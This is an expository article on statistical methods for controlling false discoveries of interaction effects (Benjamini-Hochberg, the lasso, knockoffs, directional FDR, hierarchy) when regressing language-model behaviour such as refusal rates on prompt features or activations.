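# Controlling false discoveries of interaction effects when explaining model behaviour statistically

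## Regressing a model's behaviour on many candidate terms

Regression is a family of statistical methods that express an outcome as a sum of contributions from measured variables, plus noise. Researchers use it to explain what a trained AI model does. They run the model on many inputs, record its behaviour alongside properties of each input or of the model's internal state, and estimate how much each property contributes. Sometimes a combination of properties has an effect beyond the sum of their separate contributions, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, a language model might answer questions about poisons and write crime fiction on request, yet refuse to write crime fiction about poisons. Searching for interactions involves examining many candidates, some of which will appear real by chance. Methods for excluding these false discoveries come mostly from two branches of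 statistics, multiple testing and variable selection.

### A regression of refusal

Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes a language model refuse. She collects 2,000 prompts and marks each for 30 binary features, such as whether it mentions a weapon, asks for fiction or names a religion. For each prompt, she samples 20 answers and records the share that are refusals. The simplest regression gives each feature one coefficient, which measures its main effect, the feature's own contribution to the fitted share of refusals.

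To let features combine, she adds a column for each pair of features, equal to 1 when a prompt has both and 0 otherwise. That column is the product of the two original ones. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani (2026), in *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, write the full model as

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \beta_j X_{ij} + \sum_{j<k} \gamma_{jk} X_{ij} X_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is the refusal share for prompt $i$, $X_{ij}$ is 1 if the prompt has feature $j$, $p$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The coefficients $\beta_j$ belong to the main effects and the $\gamma_{jk}$ to the pairwise products.

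Suppose a model refuses 5% of the time when a prompt has neither a weapon nor a request for fiction, 15% with the weapon alone and 10% with the request for fiction alone. If the two effects add, it should refuse 20% of the time when a prompt has both. If it actually refuses 50% of the time, the product coefficient $\gamma_{jk}$ is the extra 30 percentage points. In general, an interaction is a part of the response that cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of the variables involved.

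A product is one kind of derived term, which is any column computed from the original variables. If the researcher had also recorded prompt length, she could add its square, or an indicator for prompts longer than 200 words. Binary features allow fewer derived terms, because squaring a 0/1 column leaves it unchanged.

### Prompts, activations and evaluation factors

In the refusal example, the regressors are features of the input. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) ran a small real experiment of this kind in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. They gave two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, the sum "3+2=" preceded by combinations of 17 prompt components, which were seven instructions and ten worked examples, five of them wrong. Each prompt could include at most one instruction and any subset of the examples, and they used all 8,192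 possible prompts. The outcome was the probability that the model's next token was "5", relative to the same probability for the bare question. Their larger regression had 393 coefficients: an intercept, 17 main effects, and every product of two, three or four worked examples.

The regressors can also be activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. Researchers often re-express these with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation pattern from a few items in a large learned dictionary of features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) ranked 32,768 such features in Qwen3-1.7B by their relation to refusal. One of its rankings used the difference between a feature's mean activation on items the model refused and on items it got wrong. Such a ranking scores each feature separately, whereas a regression that included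 products of feature pairs would have about 537 million candidate product terms.

Factors that an evaluator varies on purpose are a third kind of regressor. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, regressed refusal of harmless requests on 15 personas, three tasks, nine prompt wordings and 16 models. They suspected beforehand that a persona's effect might depend on the task, because a judgement about offensive language could depend on who is asking. Their regression nonetheless included only main effects. With one category of each factor as the baseline, it had 39 columns, and including all two-way interactions would have added 516 more.

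*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) tested an interaction between two factors, a relationship and a behaviour, in its regressions for Claude and ChatGPT. It used one joint test for all the products of the two factors, with 12 degrees of freedom, and obtained p-values of .59 and .51. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if no effect exists.) A joint test avoids the problem of many separate tests, but a significant result would not have identified which combination was responsible. The large p-values do not establish whether an interaction exists.

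### How many candidates, and how many false findings

With $p$ features there are $p(p-1)/2$ pairs. Thirty features give 435 pairs, so the refusal model has 465 candidate terms, counting the individual features. Fifty features give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

Suppose that none of the 435 pairs has any effect, and the researcher tests each at the conventional 5% level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so she should expect 0.05 × 435 ≈ 22 "significant" interactions. This average holds whether or not the tests are independent. If they are independent, the chance of getting no false alarms is about two in ten billion.

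The list of significant interactions can be mostly false even when some interactions are real. Suppose 10 of the 435 pairs are real and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The researcher then finds about 8 real interactions and about 21 false ones, so nearly three quarters of what she reports is wrong. She can't tell from an individual p-value just below 0.05 whether that interaction is real.

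### Four quantities

To measure a method's performance, let $R$ be the number of terms it selects and $V$ the number of those that are null. A candidate interaction is null if it is absent under the method's definition of an interaction. Definitions differ, but in the model above, null means $\gamma_{jk} = 0$.

If a method selects $R$ terms in one analysis and $V$ of them are null, the false discovery proportion is $V/R$, or zero when $R = 0$. It is unobservable because $V$ is unknown. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is its expected value over repetitions of the analysis. The familywise error rate is the probability that $V$ is at least 1. Power is the expected share of the real effects that the method selects.

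If a procedure that guarantees an FDR of 10% makes 100 discoveries, roughly 10 or fewer should be false (Barber and Candès, 2015, *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs*). That is an average, and any single analysis can do worse. Under a 10% FDR, the probability that half or more of the selections are null can be as high as 20%, a bound that follows from an exercise in *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026).

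If none of the candidate interactions is real, every selection is false, so the false discovery proportion is 1 whenever the method selects anything, and the FDR equals the familywise error rate. A 10% guarantee then means that, on average, at most one analysis in ten selects any interactions, all of them false. A researcher who has found three interactions therefore cannot infer from the guarantee that those three are 90% likely to be real.

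When some effects are real, the FDR can be well below the familywise error rate, so a method that controls only the FDR can select more terms. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed controlling the FDR and thought it suited screening, where a modest fraction of false leads adds to the follow-up work without ruining it. The familywise rate is the better target when one false finding would spoil the conclusion. In a study of refusals, FDR control suits auditors compiling forty feature pairs to retest, while a developer about to retrain a model because of one named pair is closer to needing familywise control.

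### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Bonferroni correction, the oldest way to control the familywise error rate, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 435 pairs and a 5% level, a p-value must fall below 0.000115 to be significant. The correction is valid under any dependence between the tests, but it leaves little power to detect weak effects.

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure starts by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest rank $k$ at which

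$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the target FDR, and selects the terms with the $k$ smallest p-values. The reasoning is short. If every p-value up to a cutoff $t$ counts as a discovery, about $mt$ null terms at most should slip under it. Dividing $mt$ by the number of p-values actually below $t$ gives a cautious estimate of the false discovery proportion, and the procedure takes the most generous cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below $q$.

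Hemerik sets an exercise with five p-values that shows a feature newcomers tend to miss. The table lists the p-values in order, with the thresholds for a 5% level. The last column is for a stricter variant explained below.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0088 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.0131 |
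| 4 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.0175 |
| 5 | 0.720 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.0219 |

The two smallest p-values miss their Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds, but the third just meets its own, so $k = 3$ and the procedure selects all three. Bonferroni selects none of the five. Chance would not usually produce three moderately small p-values out of five, though none of them is strong evidence alone.

### Dependence, and the price of ignoring its form

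Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. Tests of interactions are rarely independent, because products such as weapon × fiction and weapon × religion share a feature, so their columns overlap. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended the guarantee to a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, all the p-values tend to move in the same direction as the null ones. Coefficients of overlapping columns may not meet this condition, because their estimation errors can be negatively correlated.

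According to Hemerik, the original Benjamini-Hochberg procedure often still controls the false discovery rate in practice, especially with two-sided tests. This observation is based on experience, not a theorem. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) cites a paper from the same year on how the procedure can fail for correlated two-sided Gaussian tests.

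Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version valid under any dependence, which divides every threshold by $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/m$. For five tests the divisor is 2.28, which gives the thresholds in the last column of the table, and nothing is selected. For 435 pairs it is about 6.7, so a nominal 5% becomes 0.75%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a method for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, includes this correction because its tests may be dependent.

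A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compared the power of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with that of the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli version. Each of 20,000 simulated studies measured 20 outcomes, of which 3 had a real effect that a single uncorrected test would detect 81% of the time. Benjamini-Hochberg found 1.54 of the 3 on average, with an FDR of 4.2%, while Benjamini-Yekutieli found 1.02, with an FDR of 1.2%. The outcomes were independent, so the stricter correction was unnecessary here. Where outcomes may be dependent, some of the lost power can be recovered. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives a procedure that is uniformly more powerful than Benjamini-Yekutieli and has the same guarantee under arbitrary dependence.

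### The lasso and its penalty

Separate tests become awkward when there are more candidate terms than observations, as with 50 features, their triples and 2,000 prompts. Ordinary least squares then has no unique solution. The usual alternative is the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients:

$$\hat{b} = \arg\min_{b} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Xb \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert b \rVert_1$$

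The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the terms that remain are the selected ones. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them. The all-pairs lasso applies the same idea to the main effects in $X$ and all pairwise products, collected in a second matrix $Z$, at once:

$$(\hat{b}, \hat{g}) = \arg\min_{b,\,g} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Xb - Zg \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \left( \lVert b \rVert_1 + \lVert g \rVert_1 \right)$$

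This method applies the same penalty to every term, and with 30 features the pairwise products outnumber the main effects by more than fourteen to one. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani remark that the method tends to favour spurious interactions over true main effects.

Much then depends on $\lambda$, which analysts usually choose by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, and measure its prediction error on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, then keep the $\lambda$ with the lowest average error. This procedure chooses $\lambda$ for prediction accuracy, and a model can predict well even if it includes false terms.

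Suppose a lasso regression has two candidate terms, whose columns are uncorrelated and scaled to unit length. The lasso then moves each least-squares estimate towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping at zero. Let one term have a real coefficient of 0.30, estimated at exactly 0.30, and let the other have a true coefficient of zero but an estimate of 0.06 by chance. Setting $\lambda = 0.06$ removes the null term but shrinks the real one to 0.24, for a total squared error of 0.0036. Setting $\lambda = 0.03$ keeps the null term at 0.03 and the real one at 0.27, and the error falls to 0.0018. The smaller penalty predicts better, even though it selects a false term. Because $\lambda$ controls both shrinkage and selection, choosing it by cross-validation to minimise prediction error can leave small false coefficients in the model. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *High-Dimensional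 Statistics* that a method can estimate well without giving valid statements of uncertainty.

Choosing $\lambda$ by eye has the same problem. Lauziere and colleagues chose the value at the "elbow" where their coefficients stopped shrinking quickly. The lasso then kept 126 terms for Mistral-7B and 200 for GPT-OSS-20B, including 37 of the 45 possible pairs of worked examples in each model. Adjusted R-squared, a measure of fit that allows for the number of terms, rose from 0.72 with main effects alone to 0.846 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.76 to 0.802 for GPT-OSS-20B. This is decent evidence that some of the interactions matter, but it does not show how many of the 37 pairs are null, and the elbow rule does not limit that number.

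### Three views

Researchers disagree about how to limit the interactions selected for a model. Some argue that an interaction should enter only if its main effects do, a rule called hierarchy. Strong hierarchy requires both main effects, while weak hierarchy requires at least one. Others argue that the analyst should search every pair and rely on sparsity, the expectation that few terms are real, to separate the real terms from the rest. A third group argues that the analyst should fix an error rate first and select only what meets it, using tests, resampling, fresh data or knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the variables that carry no further information about the response.

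## What makes a reported interaction false

The same finding can be false under one method's definition of a null interaction and true under another's, even if both methods guarantee an FDR of 10% on the same data. Whether an interaction is null depends on the other terms in the regression, the scale of the outcome, and whether the claim is about the world or a trained model.

### Competing definitions of the null

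Under the most common definition, a pair is null if $\gamma_{jk} = 0$ in the joint model, the single regression with all main effects and products.

A second definition uses a small regression for each pair. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani, who screen pairs this way before fitting a larger model, regress the response on $X_j$, $X_k$ and their product, and leave out all other variables. Let $R_{jk}$ be what remains of the product after subtracting its best linear prediction from $X_j$ and $X_k$. The product's coefficient in the local regression is then

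$$\tau_{jk} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, R_{jk})}{\mathrm{Var}(R_{jk})}$$

The global support is the set of pairs with $\gamma_{jk} \neq 0$, and the local support is the set of pairs with $\tau_{jk} \neq 0$. If the variables are independent Gaussians with mean zero, the two coefficients are equal, so the supports are the same. Otherwise $R_{jk}$ may be correlated with other terms that affect the response, and $\tau_{jk}$ then includes part of their effects.

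The supports can differ greatly. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani consider Gaussian variables with the same positive pairwise correlation $\rho$, and a joint model with exactly one real product, whose coefficient is $\gamma$. Every pair then has a nonzero local coefficient. It is $\gamma(\rho+\rho^2)/(1+\rho^2)$ for pairs that share one variable with the real pair, and $2\gamma\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)$ for pairs that share none. At $\rho = 0.5$ these are $0.6\gamma$ and $0.4\gamma$.

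With 30 such variables there are 435 pairs. Under the joint definition, all but one of them are null, while under the local definition none are. If a method selects 100 pairs, including the one that is not null under the joint definition, its false discovery proportion is 99% under that definition and zero under the local one.

A pair can also interact in the joint model but not in the local one. If $\rho$ is still 0.5 and the joint model has a coefficient of 1 on $X_1X_2$ and −5/3 on $X_1X_3$, the coefficient of $X_1X_2$ in the local regression is 1 − 0.6 × 5/3 = 0.

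A third definition concerns the function that produces the output, regardless of which regression the analyst fits to it. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies the general definition of an interaction to this function: variables interact if the function cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of them. This includes interactions other than products of the variables. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables, the function $(x_1^2-1)(x_2^2-1)$ is not additive, but the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ is zero in a regression on $x_1$, $x_2$ and their product.

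The definitions also differ on three-way interactions. When Chen and colleagues score their method on simulated data, they count a function such as $x_1x_2x_3$ as having three real pairwise interactions. A regression on 0/1 features that includes the triple product would give all three pairs a coefficient of exactly zero.

Sometimes an interaction is indistinguishable from a main effect in the data. Suppose every prompt that mentions a rifle ($X_1 = 1$) also counts as mentioning a weapon ($X_2 = 1$). The product $X_1X_2$ is then identical to $X_1$, so $X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2$ and $2X_1 + X_2$ are the same model. *Reluctant Interaction Modeling* (Yu, Bien and Tibshirani, 2019) uses an example of this form to argue that an analyst should prefer the main effect when both explanations fit equally well. It defines the "pure" interaction as the part of a product that no linear combination of main effects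 can capture, which is zero in this example.

The local definition is the weakest of the three for explaining a model's behaviour, because it counts the effects of anything correlated with a pair as part of that pair's interaction. The joint definition separates out the effects of correlated terms only if the analyst has included those terms.

### The scale of the outcome

Suppose an evaluator varies two factors in a prompt and records how often a model refuses. The last column of the table is the refusal rate with both factors, minus the rates with each factor alone, plus the rate with neither.

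| Scale | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Log-odds | −2.20 | −1.10 | −1.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The odds of refusal are 1 to 9 with neither factor, 1 to 3 with either one alone and 1 to 1 with both. Each factor triples the odds whether or not the other is present, so the effects add in log-odds and there is no interaction on that scale. The corresponding probabilities are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, so each factor alone raises the refusal rate by 0.15. Adding these effects gives an expected rate of 0.40 with both factors, and the observed rate is 0.10 higher, which is an interaction on the probability scale.

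Collecting more answers does not resolve this. With 10,000 independent answers in each of the four conditions, the interaction in probability has a standard error of about 0.0085 and is nearly 12 standard errors from zero, but the interaction in log-odds is still zero. In Chen and colleagues' algebraic version, $x_ix_j$ is an interaction, but $\log(x_ix_j)$ is not, because it equals the sum $\log x_i + \log x_j$.

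The choice of scale should depend on the question. Probabilities are the right scale for asking how many extra refusals a combination causes, while log-odds are more natural for questions about the model's internal computation. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities, and the log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their scores. Contributions that add in the scores therefore also add in log-odds, but they can look like interactions in probability. Lauziere and colleagues used a ratio of probabilities as their outcome, so some of the interactions they reported between worked examples may result from the choice of scale.

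Other interactions remain after a change of scale. In the earlier example of weapons and fiction, the model refused 50% of prompts with both features. Effects that added in log-odds would give about 27%, so an interaction remains on that scale. A crossover, where a factor raises refusals in one condition and lowers them in another, remains under every increasing transformation of the outcome, because such a transformation preserves the direction of each change.

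### A missing square

An omitted derived term can also produce an interaction. Suppose that $y = x_1^2$, and that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation $r$. The outcome does not depend on $x_2$. A researcher regresses $y$ on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$, with an intercept but without $x_1^2$.

The product is uncorrelated with $x_1$ and with $x_2$, because the third moments of centred Gaussian variables are zero. Its coefficient is therefore $\mathrm{Cov}(x_1^2, x_1x_2)/\mathrm{Var}(x_1x_2)$. To find both parts, write $x_2 = r x_1 + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,u$, where $u$ is standard normal and independent of $x_1$. Since $E[x_1^4] = 3$,

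$$E[x_1^3x_2] = 3r, \qquad E[x_1^2x_2^2] = 3r^2 + (1-r^2) = 1 + 2r^2$$

Subtracting the products of the means gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1^2, x_1x_2) = 3r - r = 2r, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x_1x_2) = 1 + 2r^2 - r^2 = 1 + r^2$$

The coefficient is $2r/(1+r^2)$, which is 0.8 at $r = 0.5$. The product is a proxy for the missing square because when $x_1$ is far from zero, $x_2$ tends to have the same sign, so the product tends to be large and positive where $x_1^2$ is large.

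The coefficient's standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but the coefficient does not. The table gives the approximate t-statistic (the estimate divided by its usual standard error) after adding noise with variance 1 to $y$.

| Observations | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 5.2 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 60 |

A Bonferroni correction for 435 pairs requires a t-statistic of about 3.9, so with 2,000 observations even a correlation of 0.1 usually produces a statistically significant interaction. No correction for multiple testing can remove this interaction, because the product's coefficient really is nonzero in this regression. The coefficient is zero in a regression that also contains $x_1^2$.

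Matuschek and Kliegl (2015), in *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects*, simulated a similar case with 5,000 observations of two uniformly distributed variables correlated at about 0.7. The product term had a t-statistic of 15, while neither variable had a significant coefficient. Splitting both variables at zero and running an analysis of variance also gave a strong interaction.

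They then reanalysed a survey of 7,748 young Americans that recorded how many years of education each expected to complete. The mother's and father's education had a correlation of about 0.67. In a regression without squared terms, the product of the two had a positive coefficient (t = 11.8), as if two educated parents raised expectations by more than the sum of their separate effects. Adding both squared terms made the coefficient negative (t = −3.8), and it vanished once they allowed main effects of any shape. The first regression explained 19.7% of the variance and the second 20.8%, so the wrong sign was hard to detect from the fit.

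Including squares is sensible, but Matuschek and Kliegl show that it solves the problem only when the dependence between the variables is linear. If $z$ depends on $x^2$ and the outcome depends on $x^3$, the product $xz$ contains a cubic term, which can look like an interaction. Conversely, a real interaction can appear as a square when the analyst leaves out the product. They conclude that data on dependent variables cannot show which effect is real, and that the researcher has to make the variables independent by experiment. In the Gaussian example, setting $r = 0$ makes the false coefficient zero. Lauziere and colleagues used every subset of their ten worked examples, which makes the presence of one example independent of the others, a property that prompts collected from users lack.

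The lasso also selects more false interactions when main effects are curved. Adetunji and Obeng-Gyasi (2026), in *Benchmarking Statistical Methods for Environmental Chemical Mixtures*, simulated ten correlated exposures with 500 observations and no interactions. When the main effects were linear, the all-pairs lasso selected 3.59 of the 45 pairs on average. With curved main effects it selected 6.58, and the share of datasets in which it selected no pair fell from 17.2% to 1.0%. For hierNet, a lasso variant that enforces strong hierarchy, the average rose from 4.71 pairs to 6.74. Requiring main effects gives little protection here because the variables whose curvature produces the false interactions have real main effects.

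Although squares of 0/1 features add nothing, binary features can still produce false interactions if they were made by cutting continuous variables, for example by marking prompts longer than 200 words. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* starts with an outcome that is additive in two correlated continuous variables and replaces each variable with an indicator for values above a cut point. The indicators then interact, and as the cut point rises, the product term becomes substantial relative to the main effects, even at moderate correlations.

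### A missing variable

The regression may be missing a variable that nobody recorded. Suppose a model refuses 90% of prompts that ask for working technical detail and 5% of all others, and nothing else affects refusal. The researcher has recorded only whether a prompt mentions a weapon and whether it begins with "how do I". Requests for technical detail make up 10% of prompts with neither feature, 20% of those with either one alone and 80% of those with both. The refusal rates are then 13.5%, 22%, 22% and 73%, which gives an interaction of 42.5 percentage points between two features that have no effect on whether the model refuses.

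Geneticists call the corresponding error phantom epistasis, where epistasis means interaction between genes. *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis* (de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro, 2019) analysed a causal site on the genome and two markers imperfectly correlated with it. The markers can appear to interact even when the causal site's effect is purely additive. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* describes the problem as unsolved. The best available remedy is to adjust carefully for the additive effects already observed, but this may not be enough.

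Recording the right variable in the wrong form can also produce false interactions. *Fast and general tests of genetic interaction for genome-wide association studies* simulated data without interactions and found that a test assuming additive gene effects produced far too many false positives when the sites were correlated and one of the true effects was recessive.

### Interactions in the data and in the model

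A researcher studying a language model has an advantage over the geneticist because she can edit a prompt and rerun it. In the example above, she could add a weapon to a prompt while holding the request for technical detail fixed, and see that the refusal rate did not change. The reported interaction is therefore false as a claim about the model, although it accurately describes the prompts she collected.

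The distinction also matters when a model has learned from data about the world. Let the true outcome be $x_1^2$, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.99. Then $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ have a correlation of about 0.995, so a network that learned the product would predict almost as well as one that learned the square. The network that learned the product does contain an interaction, but reporting it as a fact about the world would be false. A single query at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$ can tell the two networks apart, because the one that learned the square outputs 4 and the other outputs 0.

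Chen and colleagues' method, Diamond, searches for interactions in a fitted model and uses knockoffs to control the FDR. But they define true interactions as those on which the measured response depends, so reporting an interaction that the model has learned but that doesn't exist in the world counts as a false discovery. This definition suits a biologist who uses a network to learn about genes. An auditor who wants to know what the network does would count the same report as correct, so she can't use Diamond's error rate unchanged.

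Editing inputs to break the correlation between two features means running the model on combinations that rarely or never occur, such as $x_1 = 2$ with $x_2 = 0$ above. An interaction that appears only on such inputs is a real property of the model but may not affect its behaviour in use. The researcher therefore has to state which inputs her claim covers.

### When no coefficient is exactly zero

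All the definitions so far treat an interaction as null only if some quantity is exactly zero, which is rare in a trained model. For example, a researcher with access to the model's output scores can read the probability of a particular next token without sampling error. Two features, each present or absent, give four such probabilities, and the interaction is the sum of two of them minus the sum of the other two. These would cancel exactly only by coincidence or if the model ignored one of the features.

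Lauziere and colleagues come close to this situation because they read probabilities directly and ran every prompt in their design. Probably none of their 45 pairs of worked examples has a coefficient of exactly zero. If an interaction is false only when its coefficient is exactly zero, the 37 pairs that the lasso kept for each model are all true discoveries, and the other eight would have been too. The false discovery rate is then zero whatever the method selects, so it is uninformative.

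Statisticians knew of this problem long before language models. John Tukey remarked that the effects of any two treatments always differ in some decimal place, and that the first question should be whether the direction of the difference is clear. Barber and Candès (2016), in *A knockoff filter for high-dimensional selective inference*, quote him and explain why few regression coefficients are exactly zero when the data lack some of the true causes. Recorded variables that are correlated with the missing causes pick up their effects. The same happens when the analyst screens out variables before fitting a smaller model.

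One remedy is to choose a minimum size $\delta$, such as 2 percentage points of refusal, and treat every interaction with $|\gamma_{jk}| \le \delta$ as null. If the researcher knows the coefficients exactly, she only has to compare the size of each with $\delta$. If she estimates them from samples, she tests against $\delta$ instead of zero. An estimate of 2.3 points with a standard error of 0.4 is nearly six standard errors from zero but less than one from $\delta$, so she would not report it. She has to choose $\delta$ based on the purpose of the study and state its scale, because the value has no meaning without one.

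### The directional false discovery rate

The other remedy follows Tukey's question and counts errors of sign. Andrew Gelman and colleagues call it a Type S error when an analyst confidently claims that an effect has one direction and it has the other. Barber and Candès build this into the false discovery rate. Let $\hat S$ be the set of selected terms, and let $\widehat{\mathrm{sign}}_j$ be the direction that the method reports for term $j$. The directional FDR is

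$$\mathrm{FDR}_{\mathrm{dir}} = E\left[\frac{\#\{j \in \hat S : \widehat{\mathrm{sign}}_j \neq \mathrm{sign}(\beta_j)\}}{\max(|\hat S|, 1)}\right]$$

with $\mathrm{sign}(0) = 0$. Selecting a term whose coefficient is exactly zero is always an error, because the method must report a plus or a minus. Selecting a nonzero term with the wrong sign is also an error, which the ordinary FDR ignores. The directional FDR is therefore never smaller than the ordinary one.

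Suppose a method selects 100 interactions. Sixty are large and have the right sign, while 40 are so small that their estimated signs are equally likely to be right or wrong. None of the 100 is exactly zero, so the ordinary false discovery proportion is 0%. About 20 of the signs are wrong, so the directional proportion is about 20%. Even the directional criterion is lenient, because each negligible effect counts as only half an error on average. A list with a directional FDR of 10% may therefore consist of up to about 20% negligible effects.

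Barber and Candès prove that their existing knockoff procedure, in its slightly more conservative version, already controls this stricter rate, the directional FDR. The proof covers a linear model with Gaussian noise and at least twice as many observations as columns, and it does not assume that any coefficient is zero. For 30 features and their 435 products, it requires at least 930 prompts. The intuition is that a positive effect is less likely than a zero effect to produce a negative estimate, so a zero coefficient is the worst case for sign errors, and the original procedure already limits false discoveries in that case. Barber and Candès also cite a proof that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the directional FDR for independent, normally distributed estimates.

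The directional FDR is useful only when noise makes some signs uncertain. A researcher who measures every coefficient exactly also knows every sign, so she could report all 435 pairs without error. She would still need a minimum effect size to exclude the tiny interactions. If she samples answers, or samples prompts from a larger population, the signs of tiny effects are uncertain and the criterion excludes many of them.

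The guarantee concerns the sign of a coefficient in a particular regression, so it does not protect against omitting a squared term. In the survey of parents' education, the coefficient was clearly positive in one regression and clearly negative in the other. The sign can also depend on the scale. If a model refuses 10% of prompts with neither factor, 25% with either one alone and 45% with both, the interaction is +5 percentage points in probability and −0.2 in log-odds.

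## The case for admitting an interaction only with its main effects

Statisticians rarely put the product of two variables in a regression without also including each variable on its own. Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2013), in *A Lasso for Hierarchical Interactions*, describe this as well-established practice. John Nelder called it marginality, Michael Hamada and C. F. Jeff Wu called it heredity, and Julio Peixoto called the models that obey it well-formulated. The original argument for this practice, also known as hierarchy, was about how to interpret a regression. The hope that it would also keep out false interactions depends on real interactions usually having visible main effects.

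### The arbitrary zero

Suppose an evaluator rates the politeness of each prompt from 0 to 10, and a model's score on some measure is exactly prompt length times politeness, with no main effects. A colleague rates the same prompts from 1 to 11. His rating is $u = x_2 + 1$, so $x_1x_2 = x_1u - x_1$, and his regression needs a main effect of length with a coefficient of −1. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases. In general, if $u_1 = x_1 + a$ and $u_2 = x_2 + b$, then

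$$x_1x_2 = u_1u_2 - b\,u_1 - a\,u_2 + ab$$

If a regression has an intercept, both main effects and the product, moving the variables' zeros changes the main effects but not the product's coefficient or the fitted values. A regression with the product alone fits only for one choice of zeros. McCullagh and Nelder, whom Bien and colleagues quote, wrote that "there is usually no reason to postulate a special position for the origin". According to Schultz and Taylor-Rodriguez (2026), in *Inherited Local Shrinkage for Adaptive Functional Form Discovery*, Peixoto later proved that recoding leaves a polynomial regression unchanged if and only if it satisfies strong hierarchy. Weak hierarchy is not enough, because if a model contains $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ but not $x_2$, moving the zero of $x_1$ brings in a main effect of $x_2$.

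The argument is less convincing for features that a prompt either has or lacks, because zero then means absence and is not an arbitrary point on a scale. In the earlier example, the model refuses only when a request combines crime fiction with poisons. If both features are coded as 0 or 1, their product describes the refusals without any main effects.

Bien and colleagues' method, hierNet, subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation before multiplying columns together. A feature's main effect is then roughly its average effect over the prompts in the dataset, rather than its effect when the other feature is absent. Poisons do have a main effect in this coding, because they raise the refusal rate on average.

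### Main effects as traces of interactions

David Cox argued that variables with large main effects are more likely to have appreciable interactions, and that those interactions may matter more in practice. For 0/1 features, simple algebra shows when an interaction leaves a visible main effect. Suppose two independent features each occur in a share $q$ of prompts, and the model refuses only when both are present. Then

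$$x_1x_2 = (x_1 - q)(x_2 - q) + q\,x_1 + q\,x_2 - q^2$$

Each feature therefore has a main effect of $q$ once the columns are centred, and the two main effects together account for $2q/(1+q)$ of the variance in refusals. That is 67% if each feature occurs in half the prompts, 18% if each occurs in a tenth, and 4% if each occurs in one prompt in fifty. Cox's expectation is reasonable for common features but weak for rare ones. It fails completely if the model refuses when exactly one of the features is present and each occurs in half the prompts, because both main effects are then zero.

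### A smaller search

Hierarchy reduces the number of pairs that can produce a false alarm. Suppose a researcher has 50 features and keeps 10 main effects. Strong hierarchy allows only pairs within those 10, while weak hierarchy also allows pairs that combine one of the 10 with one of the other 40. The last column of the table gives the chance that a real interaction passes a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, assuming its t-statistic has an expected value of 4.

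| Rule | Candidate pairs | Expected false alarms at 5%, uncorrected, if all are null | t-statistic needed after Bonferroni | Chance of detecting the real interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 45 | 2 | 3.26 | 77% |
| Weak | 445 | 22 | 3.86 | 55% |
| None | 1,225 | 61 | 4.10 | 46% |

The gain in power is substantial if the pair that really interacts is still a candidate. But correcting for 45 tests is valid only if choosing the main effects does not favour pairs whose estimates are large by chance. This bias does not arise in a balanced experiment with normal noise, because the estimates of main effects and products are independent. In prompts collected from users, the columns are correlated, so the same noise can lead to selecting both a main effect and a product that includes it.

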